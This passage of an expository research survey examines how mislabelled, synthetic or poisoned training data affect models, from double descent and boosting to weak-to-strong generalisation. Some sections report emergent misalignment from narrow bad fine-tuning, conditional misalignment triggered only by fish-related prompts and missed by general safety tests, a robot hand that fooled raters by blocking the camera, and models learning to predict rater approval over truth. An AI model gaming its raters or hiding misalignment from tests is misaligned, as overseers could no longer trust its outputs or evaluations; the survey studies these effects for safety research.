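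Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that even 1% of synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving a model. This is correct in this setting, but at p = 1% the error floor is only one ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone. With 100 features, and σ² and c² both equal to 1, random error doesn't fall to the level of the floor until there are a million examples. At p = 10%, this takes 10,000 examples.

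Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the floor unless their weight falls to zero, so with unlimited real data the best choice in this model is to discard them. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small networks on handwritten digits, using a regression loss. As the synthetic share rose, the improvement from extra data slowed and then stopped. For GPT-2 models trained on children's stories, synthetic stories slowed the improvement, and the researchers expected a plateau but had not yet reached it.

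In later work with language models, the effect depended on the kind of synthetic text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that mixing natural text with synthetic rephrasings of existing text does not reduce performance at foreseeable scales. But textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch raised the loss on other kinds of text, especially when there was little data. The result for rephrasings fits the formula if they stay close to natural text and so have a small c². The paper treats its result as evidence against applying the theory of collapse to all synthetic data.

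### Bad advice in the training data

Training a language model on wrong answers about one subject can also make its answers about other subjects worse. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, tested how much bad data makes a model misaligned. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples contained subtly wrong health advice, but insecure code had to make up 75%. An internal feature that the researchers associate with toxic characters became more active at only 5% bad data, before the model's answers showed any problem. They suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a type of character the model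 learned in pretraining, because such a character would give the wrong answers in the training data, and that the same character would also behave badly elsewhere.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment, also with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples, and reported different thresholds. They describe a turning point at about 50% correct data, but moral alignment worsened noticeably only when more than 75% of the finance, health or legal examples were incorrect, and incorrect code had no effect on it. They also contradict themselves about smaller shares of incorrect data, writing in the abstract that 10–25% "dramatically" degrades performance in the subject concerned but calling the effect insignificant in the results section.

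These thresholds are hard to compare with the majority threshold of one half. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o already answered 96% to 100% of Ouyang and colleagues' questions correctly, so it did not have to learn the right answers from the correct examples alone. Both studies were also replacement experiments, so they can't show what happens as a dataset grows.

The overall share of bad examples can also hide where the harm is. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. The models gave misaligned answers to questions that mentioned fish or the sea, and did so more often when the share of poisonous recipes was higher. They gave none to general questions at any of these shares, so a safety test made up of general questions would have missed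 the problem.

Adding unrelated good data is a weak remedy because it lowers the average error rate but not the rate on the kind of input where the errors are concentrated. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that mixing ordinary conversations into bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment slightly in some cases but did not eliminate it. The bad examples also differ in how much harm they do. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of them lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which ones were chosen.

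Developers can often avoid or reverse emergent misalignment, so it is not strictly a floor. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training early prevented it while preserving more than 90% of performance on the task. In the OpenAI experiments, fine-tuning a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code suppressed the effect. Those correct examples came after the bad ones, so the result doesn't show that mixing 120 correct examples into thousands of bad ones would work as well.

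Research in 2025 found that the effect of some kinds of harmful training documents depends on how many there are rather than on their share of the data, so a larger dataset does not weaken that effect.

### Raters who are wrong in predictable ways

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea of patterned errors to human feedback in "AGI Ruin" (2022), an essay on why advanced AI might be catastrophic. Developers train AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' outputs, and Yudkowsky argues that raters make regular, predictable errors. A system that learns the ratings perfectly learns what raters approve of, including their mistakes, instead of what they want. More ratings make it better at predicting approval. If it then searches for the outputs with the highest predicted ratings, it will tend to find those that raters overrate.

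Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu made the problem more precise in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and answers questions about whether it is still there. Its training labels come from people who watch the vault through a camera. The AI could learn to report what it knows about the diamond or to predict what a person watching the camera would say. The two strategies give the same answers whenever the people are right, so no number of correct labels can distinguish them. They differ if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. Adding such cases to the training data makes the problem worse, because the people are fooled and their labels fit the second strategy.

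A simple version of this occurred in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human ratings of video clips to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp. More recently, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors even under procedures designed to help people check models more capable than themselves. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI safety research involves many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If AI agents do this research, they could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending to deceive.

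One reply is that neural networks tolerate a great deal of label error. Rolnick and colleagues' digit classifiers worked as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any wrong one. That result applies to questions that raters usually get right, but Yudkowsky's argument concerns questions on which most raters make the same mistake, so the correct label is in the minority.

A better reply is that the labels don't fully determine what a model learns. Many rules fit the same data, and a model's pretraining and design influence which one it learns. A model that already has a good grasp of diamonds and vaults might find it easier to report on the diamond than to simulate a person watching a camera, and models sometimes outperform the weaker supervisors who label their data. But raters' typical mistakes are not hard to learn, and a capable model has probably already learned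 a lot about them. When the training data contains those mistakes, predicting the rater also fits the data better than reporting the truth. The disagreement is about how training generalises, and the identifiability argument alone isn't enough to resolve it.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, accepts that these errors will occur and looks for a procedure that works despite them. The procedure builds on debate, in which two AI systems argue about a claim and people answer the small factual questions the argument depends on. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The system arguing against the claim may therefore overwrite people's answers on up to a share ε of questions. If both systems are capable enough, the one defending the claim can win only with an argument that would hold up wherever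 the errors were.

It is hard to decide which questions ε refers to. People may rarely be wrong about the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win could steer towards strange questions that people usually get wrong. As Irving points out, a low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore not enough for safety.

The same thing happens when researchers search a database for extreme values. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) studied measurements that software had extracted from scientific papers, where one paper's error can spread to others that copy it. In a test dataset with known errors, 89% of the twenty largest values were wrong before cleaning. An AI system searching for the best material would start with those values.

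In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε by experiment, since many of the questions have no trusted answers. One suggestion was to have teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions, which works only if the extra effort corrects the errors. Another was to raise ε until the procedure stops making progress and then lower it a little. The resulting ε would reflect how much caution the developers can use while still making progress, and people's actual error rate might be higher.

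## Whether larger models suffer more or less from wrong labels

Chiyuan Zhang's 2017 experiment with random labels showed that large networks can fit every wrong label in an ordinary training set. A small model can't, so it learns a rule that fits most of the examples, and that rule often gives the correct answer where the label is wrong. By this argument, wrong labels hurt larger models more.

The opposite argument is that larger models suffer less from wrong labels because they have room for both the general rule and the exceptions. If a large model stores a mislabelled photograph as an isolated exception, its answers for other photographs hardly change. A model with little spare capacity can fit the wrong label only by changing the rule it uses for other photographs.

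In linear regression both arguments hold, but at different model sizes.

### What label errors cost a linear model

Suppose a model predicts a number by adding up p weighted features, and each of its n training labels is the true value plus a random error with variance σ². The features follow a bell curve and are isotropic (uncorrelated, with equal variance). Training finds the weights that minimize the squared error on the labels. If many sets of weights fit the labels exactly, it picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

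The label errors add a certain amount to the expected squared error of each prediction. With fewer features than examples, this noise cost is

σ²p/(n − p − 1),

and with more features than examples it is

σ²n/(p − n − 1).

To derive the first formula, let X be the table of features, with one row per example, and let e be the list of label errors. The errors shift the fitted weights by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe. The expected squared length of this shift is σ² times the sum of the p diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹, and for normally distributed features each entry averages 1/(n − p − 1). With more features than examples, the shift is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹e. The calculation is the same but uses XXᵀ, which has n diagonal entries instead of p, so n and p swap places in the formula.

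| Features (p) | Examples (n) | Noise cost, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 9.1 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.11 |

Wrong labels do more harm as the model grows to 1,000 features, and less as it grows beyond that. At 900 features, the prediction errors they cause have nine times the variance of the label errors. This pattern is part of double descent, in which prediction error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the model grows. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit every training label.

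The harm from wrong labels peaks when a model has about as many features as examples, because only one set of weights fits the labels and those weights may be enormous. Suppose there are two examples with features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the correct answer is always 0. An error changes the second label to 1. The only weights that fit both labels are 0 and 10, so the model predicts 10 for a new input of (1, 1). Now add a third feature that is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second. The smallest weights that fit the labels are now about 0, 0.1 and 1, so the model predicts at most about 1.1 for any input whose features are no larger than 1.

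### Data relative to capacity

The harm from label errors depends on the ratio of examples to features, so knowing only one of these numbers isn't enough to predict it. With 900 features, the harm is 1.25σ² for 500 examples, 9.1σ² for 1,000 and 0.10σ² for 10,000. Doubling the data from 500 examples therefore makes the harm about seven times as large, but increasing it to 10,000 almost removes the harm.

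If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, the error added by label noise doesn't fall in this setting, even when the label errors are random. A model with 1,000 features and 10,000 examples has an added error of 0.11σ², the same as one with 100 features and 1,000 examples.

Most training methods also penalise large weights, which lowers the peak. *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (Zhengkang Zhang, 2024) solves a linear model with such a penalty, where feature strength falls off gradually, as it does in images and text. Without label errors, swapping the number of features and the number of examples leaves the expected error unchanged. Label errors add a term that breaks this symmetry, so a larger model is no longer interchangeable with a larger dataset.

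### When a low noise cost is no use

Label errors add little to the error of the model with 10,000 features, but the model has also learned very little. Its 1,000 examples determine only 1,000 of the 10,000 directions in which the weights can vary. If the true rule depends on all the features, the fitted weights miss an expected share 1 − n/p of it, measured in squared error, which is the bias. If the correct answers and the label errors both have a variance of 1, the bias is 0.90 and the label errors add 0.11, for a total error of 1.01. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.

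With 2,000 features, the bias is 0.5 and the total error is 1.5. The best model in the table has 100 features, with zero bias and a total error of 0.11. The second descent reduces the harm from label errors but doesn't necessarily produce a good model.

In 2020, Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out when a linear model can fit every noisy label and still predict almost perfectly, which they called benign overfitting. The features must differ greatly in strength. The rule being learned must depend mostly on a few strong features, far fewer than the number of examples, and there must be many more weak features than examples, so that the label errors are spread thinly over them. The combined variance of the weak features must also be small compared with the number of examples, or the model will use them to fit the rule as well as the errors.

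For example, suppose there are 1,000 examples, and the true rule depends only on ten features with variance 1. Another 100,000 irrelevant features have variance 0.001 each, or 100 in total. Label noise adds about 0.02σ² to the squared error, with (10/1,000)σ² from the strong features and (1,000/100,000)σ² from the weak ones. The model also wrongly attributes about 100/1,100, or 9%, of the rule to the weak features, which adds less than 1% of the signal's variance to the squared error. If each weak feature had a variance of 0.1 instead, the model would attribute about 91% of the rule to them and be nearly useless, even though label noise would still add little error.

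Neural networks don't usually meet these conditions fully. For instance, Mallinar and colleagues' networks still had substantial error when they fitted flipped labels. Widening a network may not spread the label errors more thinly either. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) analyses a linear network that passes its inputs through a layer of random weights. The part of its error due to label noise grows steadily with width, so an intermediate width is best when the noise is large relative to the number of examples. That part probably grows because the added units only recombine the same inputs, whereas each added feature in the regression example was new.

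### A model too simple for its labels

A model can also be too simple to learn accurately when some labels are wrong, even with unlimited data. *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2008) proves this for boosting, which builds a classifier by adding up many simple rules with different weights. Boosting methods usually choose the weights by minimising a convex loss. This is easy to do, but the penalty keeps growing as the classifier contradicts a label more strongly.

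For any rate of random label errors above zero, Long and Servedio constructed a dataset that these boosters can learn from clean labels, but on which their accuracy is no better than 50% when they are trained on noisy labels. According to *The perils of being unhinged* (2021), the theorem covers the losses of AdaBoost and LogitBoost, two popular methods. In the journal version, Long and Servedio (2010) added that stopping training early or limiting the weights does not help.

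They also devised a concrete test case, which *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (2015) describes. Each example has 21 features, all either +1 or −1, and so is the label. The correct label is always the majority of the features, but the examples come in three kinds:

| Kind of example | Share of examples | Features that match the correct label | Score with 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
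| Large margin | 25% | All 21 | 2.83 |
| Puller | 25% | All of the first 11, none of the last 10 | 1.27 |
| Penaliser | 50% | 5 of the first 11, 6 of the last 10 | −0.03 |

The last column gives the scores for the weights that minimise LogitBoost's loss with unlimited data. These weights are about 0.187 for each of the first 11 features and 0.078 for each of the last ten. The classifier picks the correct label when the score is positive, so it gets every penaliser wrong, and penalisers make up half of all examples.

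Equal weights would classify everything correctly, but they would give large-margin examples a score 21 times as high as the others. A wrong label on a large-margin example therefore brings a severe penalty. Only small weights keep that penalty down, and they leave the other examples with scores close to zero and a high loss. Moving weight towards the first 11 features raises the pullers' scores a lot and lowers the penalisers' scores only a little. The lowest average loss is 0.531 with the uneven weights and 0.566 with equal ones. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) gives much the same explanation for LogitBoost's failure in experiments.

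*Boosting in the presence of outliers* reports test errors of 28.2% for AdaBoost and 26.6% for LogitBoost on this problem with 10% of labels flipped. Two methods with non-convex losses had errors of 11.0% and 9.8%. Errors this close to 10% suggest that 10% of the test labels were also flipped, in which case AdaBoost's error against the correct labels would be about 23%. AdaBoost and LogitBoost probably had errors below 50% because the penalisers' scores are so close to zero that chance variation in a finite sample leads to many of them being classified correctly.

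Researchers have since disagreed about what causes the failure. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute it to the linear classifier, not to the loss or the boosting algorithm. An earlier version, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), had warned against blaming any one of the three. Their booster also uses a convex loss and fails with linear classifiers, but with several richer kinds of model it learns the best possible predictor from the same data at any noise level. In this case, the same wrong labels do less harm to a richer model, because a model that can score each kind of example separately would give all three kinds the same score, 2.2 at a 10% error rate, and so classify them all correctly.

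### Image networks of different sizes

Larger networks seem to tolerate wrong labels better in experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, who diluted clean labels with random ones. With 100 random labels for each clean one, a network with four convolutional layers, which detect the same pattern anywhere in an image, reached 91% accuracy on handwritten digits. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached 40%, and fully connected networks with one, two or four hidden layers fell in between. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a 101-layer network also lost accuracy more slowly than networks with four or six layers as the share of random labels grew.

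However, these networks differ in design as well as size. A convolutional network suits images better than a perceptron regardless of parameter count, and the 101-layer network has shortcut connections that the smaller ones lack. The comparison supports choosing a suitable architecture, but it doesn't show the effect of size alone.

Boopathy and Fiete (2024), in *Unified Neural Network Scaling Laws and Scale-time Equivalence*, kept the design fixed and varied the width. They trained networks on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and CIFAR-10, with clean labels or with 20% label noise. They also varied the number of training images from 100 to 50,000 and trained for up to 100 passes over the data. The results differed for the three kinds of growth:

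- With more training, the extra error due to wrong labels persisted or grew.
- With larger networks, it also persisted or grew. On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the largest networks did worse than medium-sized ones.
- With more data, it faded. On digits and house numbers, it had almost vanished at the largest dataset size.

These results support the view that more labels cancel out random errors, and they count against the idea that making the model larger is enough to overcome them. But Boopathy and Fiete measured squared error, which also rises when a network gives the right answer with less confidence, so the share of wrong answers may have changed less.

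They explain the results by arguing that a larger network gets further in the same amount of training. In their theory, progress depends on size multiplied by training time. If s is the strength of a pattern in the data, p the size and t the time, the part of the pattern that the network hasn't learned shrinks as

e^(−s²pt),

while the error it has picked up from noisy labels grows as

(1 − e^(−s²pt))/s,

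leaving out the learning rate. Weak patterns, with a small s, take longest to learn and amplify noise the most. A larger network trained for the same time has therefore absorbed more of the noise, and stopping it sooner should undo much of the harm.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Size and training time traded off as predicted when the researchers used plain gradient descent, provided that they measured size as the cube root of the parameter count. But they ran the label-noise experiments with Adam, a different training method. With Adam, the largest networks needed more passes over the data than medium-sized ones, contrary to the theory.

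Other experiments suggest that wrong labels damage only part of a large network. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained networks of many widths on 4,000 handwritten digits and on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They replaced some training labels with random ones and kept the test labels clean. Test error showed double descent, with a higher peak when more labels were wrong. In networks too small to fit every label, the wrong labels made little difference on CIFAR-10 and slightly reduced the error on digits.

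Umar and colleagues then compared the hidden features of networks trained on clean and noisy labels. They found each image's nearest neighbour in one network's features and checked how close the two images were in the other's. In very wide networks, the hidden features were almost equivalent whether the labels were clean or moderately noisy. The networks differed mostly in the outputs that the last layer computes from those features. This fits the idea that a large network learns the general structure despite the label errors, but its predictions still suffer. Retraining only the last layer on a small set of clean labels might therefore help, though the comparison doesn't test that. With entirely random labels, the hidden features were worse than those of a network with random weights.

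### Sums with wrong answers

In most tasks it is hard to tell whether a network has learned a general rule or only many local patterns. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, avoided this problem by using modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The numbers run from 0 to 112, so there are 12,769 possible sums. They took half of these sums for training, gave a chosen share of them random wrong answers, trained networks with one hidden layer on them, and tested the networks on unseen sums with correct answers.

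The hidden layer ranged from 17 to 4,097 units, giving networks of about 6,000 to 1.4 million parameters. Test error followed double descent in all the main variations of the training method, the noise level and the arithmetic operation. Once a network was large enough to fit all the wrong answers, making it larger either improved or did not change its accuracy on new sums.

The threshold depended on regularisation as well as size. Liu and Lu used weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. Stronger weight decay limits what a network can fit, so a network had to be larger to store all the wrong answers. A network of a given size could therefore be on either side of the peak, depending on the weight decay. Some designs can't store all the errors at any size. For example, a network that ignores the order of the two numbers must give the same answer for 3 + 5 and 5 +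 3, so it can't fit a wrong answer for only one of them.

At an error rate of 80%, the large networks were inaccurate on new sums, although they had learned the rule. To find the rule, Liu and Lu treated the weights of each hidden unit as a mixture of waves over the numbers 0 to 112, then kept only the strongest wave in each unit. The filtered network solved new sums almost perfectly, while the part they removed had stored most of the wrong answers. The full network's output combines both parts, so the stored errors spoiled its answers to other sums.

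About 1,280 of the 6,384 training sums still had correct answers in this experiment. That is enough evidence for the rule, because the correct answer appeared 20% of the time and each wrong one only about 0.7% of the time. But the filter works only because researchers already know that networks solve this task with waves. Accuracy improved much less when Liu and Lu separated the units into rule and memory parts without that knowledge. For an ordinary task, there may be no practical way to extract the rule.

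Early stopping could also be less effective than other studies suggest. It relies on networks learning the general rule before they memorise the errors, but Liu and Lu's networks began to fit the wrong answers slightly sooner than the correct ones. The same happened with handwritten digits. In both cases, Liu and Lu computed each training step from the whole dataset. Most networks train on small batches, so the finding may not apply to them.

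Liu and Lu's results on size differ from Boopathy and Fiete's, in which some of the largest networks did worse. Training time may be one reason. Liu and Lu trained for 200,000 passes with weight decay, long enough for the networks to learn an exact rule, while Boopathy and Fiete stopped after 100. The task may also matter, since photographs of objects don't follow a rule as simple as addition.

### Language models of different sizes

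*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The researchers fine-tuned each model on sentiment classification, question answering and translation after giving 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples wrong answers. For sentiment they reversed the label, and for the other two tasks they substituted the answer to a different example. The table shows each model's score with clean labels and how many points it lost with the wrong answers added.

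| Task and measure | Model | Clean score | Lost at 20% | Lost at 30% | Lost at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 15.8 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 3.7 | 12.8 | 36.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 9.0 |
| Questions (word overlap) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 7.1 | 16.1 | 18.3 |
| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 6.7 | 33.5 | 11.8 |
| Translation (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
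| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The paper concludes that wrong labels hurt smaller models more on sentiment and translation, and larger models more on question answering, but only the translation results clearly fit this pattern. At a 40% error rate, the mid-sized model lost the most on the other two tasks. Llama-2 lost 33.5 points on question answering when 30% of the answers were wrong, but only 11.8 when 40% were wrong. The error rate alone can't explain this difference, which suggests that results vary widely between training runs.

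GPT-2's small loss on questions is also misleading, because it scored only 35.5 with clean labels and its score had less room to fall. In translation, it lost 3.2 points, nearly two thirds of its score. The three models also come from different developers and were trained on different text, so size is only one of many differences between them. The researchers updated all of GPT-2's parameters but only small added modules in the other two. They tested the effect of this difference on sentiment at a 40% error rate, and GPT-2's accuracy was almost the same with added modules (73.9%) as with all parameters updated (75.5%).

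A cleaner comparison of sizes comes from research on safety probes, the small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* includes seven sizes of the same model family, Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes with between 32 and a million labels. They measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a random pair of examples the wrong way round, which is 50% for guessing. For probes that detect false statements by reading all the model's layers, the error was approximately

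E = F + (0.5 − F) × 3,400/(3,400 + D√N),

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels, and F = 0.15/N^0.22 is the floor for that size. Doubling the model's size lowers the floor by about 14%. Larger models also approach their floor with fewer labels. When the researchers fitted each size separately, the probe covered half the distance from guessing to the floor with 8,200 labels on the smallest model and 240 on the largest.

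The researchers never varied the label error rate, and their labels are not all correct. They took the labels for true and false statements from a database of facts, so those labels should have fairly few errors. In the data on harmful requests, an automatic check flagged the label as doubtful in 5.26% of pairs, and the researchers kept those pairs. The labels for policy violations combine human votes, listed categories and the judgements of language models, and are probably the least reliable. Error also changed least regularly with model size on that task, and the researchers suggest label noise may be the reason.

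Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at random and each label is therefore worth 0.64 clean ones, as the theory for two classes predicts. With 10,000 labels, the formula predicts that the error would rise from 28.0% to 31.4% for the smallest model and from 7.6% to 8.5% for the largest. The largest model's error would rise less because its learning curve has already flattened, so having the equivalent of about a third fewer labels makes less difference. This prediction assumes that wrong labels only reduce the effective number of labels. Labeling mistakes that follow a pattern could also raise the error that would remain even with unlimited labels.

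In this case, a larger language model helps mainly by giving a small classifier better features. This is different from giving a classifier more capacity to memorise its labels. In most experiments, increasing the parameter count does both, which may be one reason their results conflict.

### Wrong test labels and the choice of model

Errors in a test set can also make a larger model look better than it is. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on the mislabelled ImageNet images for which crowd workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first.

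The mislabelled images made up only 2.9% of the test set after the researchers removed those without an agreed label. To simulate a less reliable dataset, they removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of mislabelled ones. When that share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50, a larger version of the same design, when both were scored against the corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, a network with 11 layers overtook one with 19 after the share rose by 5 percentage points. The larger networks still scored higher against the original labels.

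A small share of mislabelled images can make a smaller model more accurate overall than a larger one if the two differ greatly on those images. Suppose the larger model is 4 points more accurate on correctly labelled images but 40 points less accurate on mislabelled ones. The smaller model is more accurate overall once mislabelled images exceed 4/44, or about 9%, of the total.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that high-capacity models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes more closely, but they acknowledge other explanations. For years, researchers chose network designs partly by their scores on these same flawed test labels, which would favour designs that reproduce the errors. Northcutt and colleagues' method of finding the errors may also have exaggerated the reversal. They used ResNet-50 to flag suspicious ImageNet labels and counted an image as correctable only if people agreed with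 the label the software proposed. This gives networks whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's an advantage on the corrected labels, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

Later audits show that more capable models don't always agree more with wrong labels. Land and Bikel's method for finding errors relies on stronger language models disagreeing with wrong answer keys more often than weaker ones do. Training data may explain the difference. Northcutt and colleagues' classifiers, like Larson and Leach's, learned from labels collected in much the same way as the test labels, so they could pick up the same mistakes. Language models learn mostly from other text, which gives them evidence against a wrong answer key.

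## Learning from a weaker supervisor's labels

A weak supervisor is a person or model that labels training data for a more capable model, the student. Its errors come from its own limits, so it tends to get the same kinds of input wrong. In the extreme case, it always gives the same answer to the same input, so its error rate on any single input is either 0% or 100%. A student that learned the supervisor's label for every input would repeat all of its mistakes. In practice, students often make fewer mistakes than their supervisors, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation.

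### A small model as the teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment. They wanted to know whether people could train AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used small language models in place of the people. The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
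2. Fine-tune a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

The performance gap recovered is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the score from step 3. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 50% of the gap. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly recovers 0%.

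The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
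| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Changes little |

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the two models were close in size, training with the added term did slightly worse than ordinary training.

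With unlimited labels, ordinary training should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor. The students in these experiments began to copy their supervisors even with limited training sets. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Every example was still new, so the student was learning the supervisor's pattern of errors rather than memorising individual examples. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the preference task, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

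Larger students matched the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. Human errors may be easier to fit, because capable models have probably already learned a lot about them, whereas these students had probably learned little about the errors of small language models. The students' pretraining data also included a lot of human writing on similar tasks, so the labels may only have had to draw out what they had already learned. Both differences make the experiment easier than the problem it represents, in which people supervise models more capable than themselves.

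### Mistakes that are hard to copy

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain two ways a student can outperform a supervisor whose errors are not random. The student can give right answers to inputs that the supervisor labelled wrongly (pseudolabel correction) and to inputs that the supervisor could not label (coverage expansion).

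One example of a weak supervisor is a crude rule for judging film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. It therefore mislabels a review that calls a film an incredible waste of time, but correctly labels close paraphrases that use "horrible" instead. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer can't reproduce the mistake without also contradicting the correct labels on the other paraphrases. If the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones, the student fits the labels best by getting the mislabelled review right.

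This is again a majority vote, but the student's representation determines which labels are counted together. The local error rate is 0% or 100% for a single review, but it may be 11% across all the reviews that the student treats as similar.

Coverage expansion works similarly. When a review uses neither word, some of its paraphrases use one of them, and the student extends their labels to the review.

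Both effects depend on how the student represents the text. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words could give "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and every other word zero. It would fit the labels perfectly, repeat every mistake and have no basis for classifying the remaining reviews. Their actual student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents texts by meaning, so paraphrases end up close together.

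For a student that treats neighbouring inputs alike, they prove that its error within one class is at most

d + α(1 − 3c/2),

where α is the supervisor's error rate in that class and d is how often the student disagrees with the supervisor. The constant c measures how well the correctly labelled inputs connect to the wrongly labelled ones. If c is 0.8, any large enough group containing half of the correctly labelled inputs has neighbours among at least 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. With no connections, c is zero and the bound is d + α, which is no help. The theorem also requires α to be below one half. For students that treat only most neighbours alike, a similar bound holds with a stricter definition of c.

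| True sentiment | c | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Student's error on unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student's figures are the worst of five training runs. The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, where the connections were weaker and the labels worse. The theory predicted this difference, with a sharper version of the bound giving 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones. The values of c are estimates from a random search for badly connected groups, and a longer search might have found lower values.

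*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this work and attributes the connections to inputs that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. For example, suppose a supervisor recognises dogs by their faces but not by their tails. It correctly labels a photograph that shows both, and a student that notices tails can learn from this photograph what a dog's tail looks like. The student can then recognise a dog from a photograph that shows only the tail.

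Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that when the task is to predict a number, the student's improvement over its supervisor is given by the misfit, meaning the student's remaining error on the supervisor's labels. In the simplest case, if the supervisor's squared error is 5 and the student's predictions differ from the labels by a squared error of 2, the student's own squared error is 3. This holds only if the student can represent the truth. If it can't, it may disagree with some labels because it failed to learn things the supervisor got right.

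### A supervisor that fitted its own noise

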